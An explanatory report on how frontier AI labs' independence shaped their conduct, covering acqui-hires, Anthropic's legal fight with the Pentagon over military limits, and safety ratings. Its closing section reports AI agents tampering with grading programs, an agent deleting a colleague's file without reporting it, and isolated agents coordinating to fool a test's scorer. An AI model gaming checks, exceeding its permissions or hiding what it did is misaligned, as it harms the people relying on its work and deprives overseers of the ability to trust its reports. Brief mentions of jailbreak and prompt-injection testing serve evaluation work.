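Several smaller labs lost much of their independence without going bankrupt. In each case, a large company hired the founders and leading researchers, paid the start-up for a licence to its technology, and left the rest of the business behind. Investors got some of their money back. Because the large company had not formally bought the start-up, it had a better chance of avoiding a merger review.

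In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman's public benefit corporation, only nine months after Inflection had raised $1.3 billion. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence. Inflection still had money, but its chatbot earned little, and it would have needed much more money to compete with the largest labs. Inflection had a duty to weigh the public interest, but that did not oblige investors to fund it or researchers to stay.

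Adept, which built AI agents for office work, had raised more than $400 million when Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several other founders in June 2024. Adept said that if it had kept developing its own large models, it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money. Two months later, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its popular app but largely stopped building its own large models.

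Safe Superintelligence had more in common with Anthropic's original purpose. After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to make a safe superintelligence their first product, so that they would not have to weigh launch dates against safety. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had nothing to sell. Meta then tried to buy it. Sutskever refused, so Meta hired Gross, the chief executive. Sutskever took over his job, and the lab carried on.

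Sutskever's refusal shows that a founder can keep a lab independent even when a much richer company wants to buy it. But having patient investors did not stop Meta from making Gross an offer. No public evidence suggests that his departure changed the lab's safety work. The lab also had no product on sale, so it had not faced customers pressing for an early release.

Anthropic would be harder to take apart in this way. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so even Meta would struggle to tempt them with money. Anthropic can also use its revenue to pay researchers, an option Inflection and Adept lacked. A rival could still hire small groups of specialists, especially if Anthropic's shares fell.

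### If AI investment fell

In a slump, Anthropic's income could drop much faster than its bills. Many customers pay only for what they use and have no multi-year contract, and the five largest provide about a quarter of revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that about 70% of the combined $630 billion value of seven large computing contracts was "non-cancellable".

By June 2026, customers had begun to question what they were getting for their money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Anthropic's sales kept growing after that, but lower prices and contract discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, partly offsetting the gain from increased use.

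If Anthropic's revenue fell by half and stayed there, it would take in about $34 billion in the first year and have $70.7 billion of commitments to pay. Its reserves would easily cover the $37 billion gap. But by the end of 2030, its commitments would have exceeded its revenue by a total of almost $300 billion, even before staff costs, which is more than all the money it has now. Anthropic would have to cancel contracts, renegotiate them or raise more money when investors were least willing to invest.

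Anthropic could cancel its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, at 90 days' notice, according to Fried. SpaceX, which has a competing AI business, could cancel too. That would save Anthropic money in a slump, but could leave it short of computing power if demand were strong.

Managers would feel the pressure long before the cash ran out. Even with two years of money left, they might release a model early to win back customers, or stop safety research that didn't help sell anything. But a slump that hit every lab might also slow the race between them. Anthropic could then use computing power that customers no longer wanted for safety tests at little extra cost, because it would have to pay for much of that power anyway.

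DeepMind and Meta's AI groups would be less likely to run out of money than labs that rely on outside investors, since advertising revenue would keep funding them unless the whole economy suffered. But they might lose their budgets sooner, because Pichai or Zuckerberg could cut research in the first bad quarter to reassure shareholders, even with billions in profit. Researchers whose work did not improve a product would have the weakest case for keeping their funding, and many safety researchers would be among them.

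Alphabet would also suffer from trouble at Anthropic, because it is a large shareholder and a landlord owed more than $100 billion in future payments. It has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. If Anthropic were close to failure, Google would have good reasons to rescue it and could ask in return for voting rights, which its current shares lack. Competition authorities might object, but they would have to weigh a takeover by Google against the collapse of one of Google's strongest rivals.

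## What happened when governments pressed for military use

Between late 2025 and April 2026, the US Defense Department made much the same demand of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It wanted to use their models for anything the law allows, including its most sensitive work. The three companies had to decide within about two months of each other, and any that refused risked losing government favour as well as revenue. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI and Google agreed.

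### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already a willing military supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could pick a target and fire without a person deciding.

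That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei gave the reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model might follow everyone in a database of phone locations, where an analyst can follow only a few suspects. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

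In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The same month, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that the executive's questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

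Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could be used to sabotage or spy on military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

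The ban on commercial activity was the most dangerous part of Hegseth's post for Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military and also supply the computing power Anthropic runs on. If they had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic could have lost access to its chips within days, however much cash it had.

The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

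### Two courts reach different answers

The department relied on two laws for its designation, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It did so on 9 March.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
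| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | Anthropic lost by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The administration then allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government had also kept discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

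In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

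In September the same court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. The court found that Anthropic's motives made no difference under the 2018 law. It also found that Anthropic's inability to access an installed model didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic would train the new versions the military would need.

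The California ruling weakens part of this reasoning. The refusals it discusses happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. For the military version, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The majority's argument about speech is stronger. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department had responded by giving it a large contract. The department acted against Anthropic only after the company rejected the clause, as the majority observed in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin had answered a similar point by noting that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute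 reached the newspapers. Both accounts of the timing are accurate, but because Anthropic made its refusal public, it is hard to tell whether the department was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, thought Congress had deceptive acts in mind. She warned that the company that replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's reading stands, any supplier that refuses a contract term could lose far more than the contract, whether it is an independent lab or part of Alphabet.

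Neither case was over at the start of December 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that they probably would, because that court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal the California decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling stops the wider boycott.

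### What refusing cost

The largest contract at stake was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's later growth figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the full contract equalled less than four days of sales. Anthropic had much more to lose from the designation. It told the California court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would have been about a tenth of a year's sales at the first-quarter rate.

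The losses on record are smaller than that. More than 100 business customers, many of them frightened, and some investors contacted Anthropic about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Claude by June (Fortune, 2026). None of this is clearly visible in Anthropic's total revenue, which more than doubled between the first and second quarters.

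Anthropic could not have known in February that refusing would do it little harm, because nobody could have counted on a judge suspending most of the penalty within four weeks. Larkfield had five months of cash and might not have lasted long enough to benefit from such a ruling if its cloud supplier had obeyed Hegseth's post. Anthropic also gained from refusing, as Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend and the company won admirers among its competitors' staff.

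Government pressure on Anthropic continues. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors that government actions could reduce revenue, disrupt business and damage its reputation. Nolan lists the Pentagon dispute among the risks the prospectus described. The next time Anthropic refuses a government demand over military use, the change in its share price that day will give an estimate of the financial cost.

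### How Google gave up its limits

Google started with a stricter position than Anthropic's. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised the founders that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. The promise had few safeguards. Google didn't publish its terms, the safety board met once, and later talks about an independent structure failed.

Google as a whole adopted limits on military work only after employees protested. It had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, in 2017. When the work became public in March 2018, employees petitioned against it, writing that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

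A few days later Sundar Pichai published a set of AI principles that committed Google not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. He said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some required certifications, which makes the withdrawal a weaker example of sacrifice than the contract's value suggests.

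The 2014 promise weakened as Google sold more to governments. *Time* reported in August 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had asked their leaders that May to end contracts with military organisations. They were worried about reports that Google sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli military under an agreement called Project Nimbus. Google replied that the agreement did not cover highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. But the complaint showed how a parent company can get around a promise made to a division, because Google Cloud could sell DeepMind's models to an army without DeepMind working for that army itself.

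Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new version in a blog post. They argued that countries were competing to lead in AI, that democracies should win, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. The new principles still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

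Hassabis may sincerely have changed his mind. AI was far less useful to armies in 2014, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since persuaded many people that democracies needed better weapons. Washington had issued no public ultimatum, so Google gave its reasons before the pressure was greatest. But the change came 15 days after Trump took office, and it removed the text that employees would have quoted a year later.

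Google therefore had no public ban to break when the Pentagon asked for Gemini on classified networks. It signed in April 2026, over objections from hundreds of employees. According to press reports, the contract allowed any lawful government purpose and gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. It stated that Gemini was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it did not include the kind of contractual ban Anthropic had insisted on.

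Alphabet could have afforded to refuse. In July 2025 the department had offered Google an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same size as Anthropic's, and Alphabet takes in that much every three and a half hours. But Alphabet had far more to lose in its other dealings with the government. Google also sells cloud services to other federal agencies, and the Justice Department was fighting it in court over its dominance in search and advertising. There is no evidence that officials used any of this against Google. Still, a displeased government has more ways to hurt a parent company with many businesses, and the company's executives will know this even if no official says so.

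### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's rules banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. It said it wanted clearer rules that would permit work such as defensive cybersecurity, and it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it began working with the defence company Anduril on systems to stop drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

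OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, hours after the government turned against Anthropic. The company accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It would enforce these limits by running the models in the cloud and using its own safety software and cleared staff. In a leaked memo, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that this was "safety theater". Within days, Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked rushed and opportunistic, and OpenAI obtained stronger wording on surveillance. A supplier the department needed could therefore get some concessions even after signing.

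Meta's licence for its Llama models used to prohibit military use. On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, which it later extended to several allied governments. Meta said it wanted to support American security and make American open models the world standard. Three days before the exception, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on a Llama model. The ban had not stopped them because anyone could download the weights, so keeping it would mainly have restrained customers who obey licences. In May 2025 Meta announced that it would develop headsets for soldiers with Anduril. No published account of these decisions describes a body inside Meta with the power to object.

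### The case for leaving the limits to the government

Many people think Anthropic was wrong to refuse. They argue that Americans elect a president and a Congress, who can write rules for weapons and surveillance and be voted out if people dislike them, while nobody elected Amodei. On this view, the responsible course is to help a democratic government do lawful things, and a company that overrides the government's judgement is taking power it hasn't earned, however good its intentions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the administration, the America First Policy Institute, makes the practical argument that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military can't plan around an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

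This argument is strongest when there are few suppliers. If the four or five companies with the best models all adopted the same limits, they would in effect be making defence policy. Someone who approved when Anthropic refused to help with surveillance might object if a company refused to help defend Taiwan.

One company's refusal doesn't block a government policy. The department could buy from other suppliers, and did, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers but objected to the punishment that went beyond that. The law may also be out of date in the disputed area, in which case a limit to "lawful" uses gives the public little protection until Congress acts.

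A company has a stronger case for limiting how a customer uses its product when the limit rests on knowledge the customer lacks. Anthropic knows more than any general about how often Claude makes mistakes, so its refusal to let Claude select human targets resembles an aircraft maker's refusal to certify a plane for a storm. Its limit on surveillance depended partly on a judgement about what rights Americans should have, a question on which the company has no special expertise. A critic could reasonably accept the first limit but want Congress to decide the second.

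### Independence or conviction?

Anthropic's leaders were evidently able to refuse because the company was independent. Amodei negotiated with the department, attended the meeting and announced the decision. Amazon and Google, which had strong reasons to avoid a fight with the Pentagon, held only non-voting shares. If Google had owned Anthropic outright, Pichai could have signed on its behalf, as he could for DeepMind.

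But OpenAI was also independent, with a nonprofit in control, and it signed within hours of Anthropic's punishment. An independent lab can therefore agree as easily as refuse, and the two labs must have differed largely because of the people in charge or their circumstances.

The people involved are the more obvious explanation. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over how to build AI responsibly, and the company's military terms had included the two limits since before anyone demanded their removal. Without that earlier record, the only evidence that Amodei refused out of conviction would be the refusal itself. DeepMind's founders also had convictions in 2014, when they asked for a broader ban than Anthropic ever did, but eleven years later Hassabis publicly defended its removal. Outsiders can't tell whether his views had changed or he couldn't get better terms from inside Alphabet.

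Circumstances also made it easier for Anthropic to refuse. Hegseth had praised its model's "exquisite capabilities", and most of its customers were private businesses. Its relations with the administration were already poor, so it had less goodwill to lose than Google or OpenAI. It lost a customer by refusing, but its research did not slow. In the same month, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, so it resisted the government while loosening a rule that would have held back its own models.

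These few cases fit the idea that, to keep a limit under pressure, a lab needs both independence and leaders who care about that limit. They give little support to the idea that Anthropic's legal structure explains its refusal. American law lets the board of an ordinary company turn down a contract, and no public account credits Anthropic's trustees with the decision. Anthropic's stated purpose doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, so a different chief executive could have accepted Hegseth's terms on 27 February and argued, as Google's leaders had, that helping a democracy defend itself benefits humanity.

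## Do safety ratings and tests favour independent labs?

Public disputes like Anthropic's with the Pentagon are rare and show little about how carefully a lab checks an ordinary release. Several organisations now grade AI developers on this routine work. If independence protected that work, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, should score higher than Google DeepMind and Meta.

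Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, after years of warning that AI could be dangerous. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's, but gave up that status in 2024. It was an independent lab for almost three years, until Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. It is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and Musk has been in charge throughout.

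### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from the companies' own publications, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then across areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

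| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall score** | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
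| **Overall grade** | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| **Overall grade, December 2025** | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |

Anthropic has the highest rating, but OpenAI's rating is closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the same letter grades for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. OpenAI's small advantage comes from its safety framework, its governance and its work on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that people might not be able to control.

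Only the current harms grade, a sixth of the overall score, mainly measures results. It covers how models perform on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards hold up, and what harm people have reported. OpenAI and Google lost marks over lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides, and Meta lost marks over the New Mexico verdict on child safety. xAI failed largely because people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors.

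The risk assessment grade also covers work the companies have done, but reviewers learn about most of it from the companies' own reports. The institute can't verify those reports and has to assume they are truthful. The rest of the score depends largely on policies, plans and openness. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Meta answered it this time. xAI did not, though it had for the previous edition.

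A company that publishes more can therefore earn a better grade without becoming safer. But openness can also expose a fault. Only OpenAI explained how its outside tests fitted with its internal use of new models, and it revealed that testers had finished after staff were already using a model widely. Competitors that gave no explanation may have done the same. The institute then told OpenAI to assess those risks earlier.

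The governance grade is of limited use for judging whether legal structure makes a lab safer, because one of its four indicators is whether the lab has a structure that puts safety before profit. Anthropic gets credit for its trust whether or not the trust has ever changed a decision. Governance is also the area where Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by the most. Judging by the letter grades, leaving it out would shrink Anthropic's overall lead by about a quarter, but Anthropic would still come first.

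The index also does not measure mission drift. Anthropic received a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although in between it withdrew its promise to pause training. Its framework still earned the best grade of the nine, even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right, because a company can weaken its policy and still have a stronger one than its rivals.

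Some of the evidence soon became outdated. Hassabis's job change, the move of Google's AI responsibility team and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers all came after July. OpenAI had received credit in the index as one of only two companies, with Anthropic, to publish a whistleblowing policy.

The raters have their own views on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and it says in a summary of the index that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. Readers who think such a ban would be foolish have reason to discount that part of the score. The reviewers also explicitly counted military work against only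 one company, Anthropic, even though Anthropic had refused some of it and OpenAI, Google and Meta had all dropped earlier bans.

### Written policies and numbers of staff

A narrower study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), compared 12 companies' frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces it and supervises this work. Companies scored well for committing to a practice in writing, whether or not they had followed through.

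Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Cohere, an independent Canadian developer, came last with 8%, so independent companies ranked both first and last. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored only 54%.

Some of the gaps are in checks that might help a cautious employee win an argument. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail anything like a bank's chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk. A large parent company usually has auditors and risk managers already, which ought to give its AI division an advantage, but Microsoft scored only 25% on the risk officer because it mentioned a related role without describing it.

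The study doesn't independently confirm the institute's grades for frameworks. Most of its authors worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose list of indicators the institute also uses, though the institute's reviewers do their own grading. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 revision, so the 34% applies to a policy that still contained the promise to pause.

Staff numbers might be a better measure of conduct, since a company has to pay the people it counts. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which suggests a few hundred people. Olson described spending on safety roles as negligible compared with the money going into more powerful models.

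The estimate is useful for judging the industry's overall effort but hard to use for ranking companies. If engineers at Larkfield spend two days a week testing models for dangerous abilities, researchers might disagree about whether to count them as safety staff. Dividing by total staff would make the ranking less reliable, because most of Alphabet's employees work on things like search, advertising and phones. A count can also miss a loss of influence, such as the one members of Google's AI responsibility team feared when the team changed divisions.

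### How often agents cheat

Labs find it harder to improve their scores with paperwork when testers measure what the models do. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent might tamper with the program that marks its work, or reach its goal by doing something it shouldn't. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

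Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
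| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. But the models from Alphabet's Google DeepMind differ far more from one another than its best model differs from Anthropic's best. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Neon cheated less than Claude Opus 5, so a comparison of only those two would have put Google ahead. The figures are also imprecise. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the top of that range is just below Neon's score. Faisal gives no result for Meta.

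An earlier test put the two leading labs in the opposite order. The British government's AI Security Institute gave models hacking exercises with set limits and counted how often they tried to break the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of 475 runs, while three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1%. The smallest gap, about 43 runs against 54, could easily be chance. The models were older and the tasks different, so this result doesn't contradict Gray Swan's, but a lab's rank can evidently change with the test.

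Developers have some control over these rates. The Decoder quotes the institute's finding that cheating is "substantially shaped" by how a company trains a model, not only by how capable the model is. A developer therefore deserves some credit for a low rate. But customers don't want agents that delete their colleagues' files, so reducing this kind of cheating also helps sales. That makes a low rate weaker evidence that the developer would put safety before profit.

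OpenAI came first despite its agents' behaviour in July. During the incident in which agents broke into Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool a test's scoring program. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem by November. Gray Swan's scenarios may also fail to capture what agents do in such large groups.

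Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, though there is no sign that this affected the results. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. It sensibly keeps its test questions secret so that companies can't train models on them, but this means outsiders can't simply repeat the test to check whether OpenAI deserved to win.

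A test with no such link to OpenAI produced a similar divide. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's did not. This comes closer than ordinary cheating does to testing what a lab will give up for safety, since strong safeguards use computing power and sometimes turn away legitimate customers. But Google's newest Gemini models were among the hardest to fool in another of Gray Swan's tests, which hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads.

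### Does ownership explain the order?

The answer depends heavily on whether xAI counts as independent. If it does, as it did until February 2026, the three independent labs average 1.86 on the AI Safety Index, barely above the 1.67 average of the two in-house divisions. If it counts as part of SpaceX, the two remaining independent labs average 2.47 and the three labs owned by larger companies average 1.33.

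The second classification fits xAI's legal position when the reviewers graded it, and puts the two independents in the top two places. With only five companies, that would happen by chance one time in ten even if ownership made no difference. The pattern also does not hold if Mistral is added as a sixth company. Mistral, a French developer that no larger company owns, came last of all nine companies with 0.33.

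SpaceX's takeover doesn't explain xAI's poor record either. In December 2025, when xAI was still independent, it had a D, a full grade below Google DeepMind. Fortune (2025) listed it above Meta, but both were well behind the leading three. Grok's image scandal also began before the takeover. The July index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and nobody with clear authority to act when a test revealed a danger.

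Google DeepMind's index score is much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, although Alphabet owns it, so it doesn't fit a simple rule that independent labs are more careful. Its founders asked for a safety board when they sold the company, and it has published safety research for years. A lab's founders may therefore explain more of its score than its current owner does, although xAI scored low despite Musk's early warnings about AI.

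Meta and xAI, the two lowest-rated of the five, are also each controlled by a single person, Zuckerberg and Musk respectively. The index's reviewers complained that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases, and that xAI's named no advisory or oversight body. Google DeepMind's arrangements were only somewhat clearer, since the reviewers couldn't tell which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.
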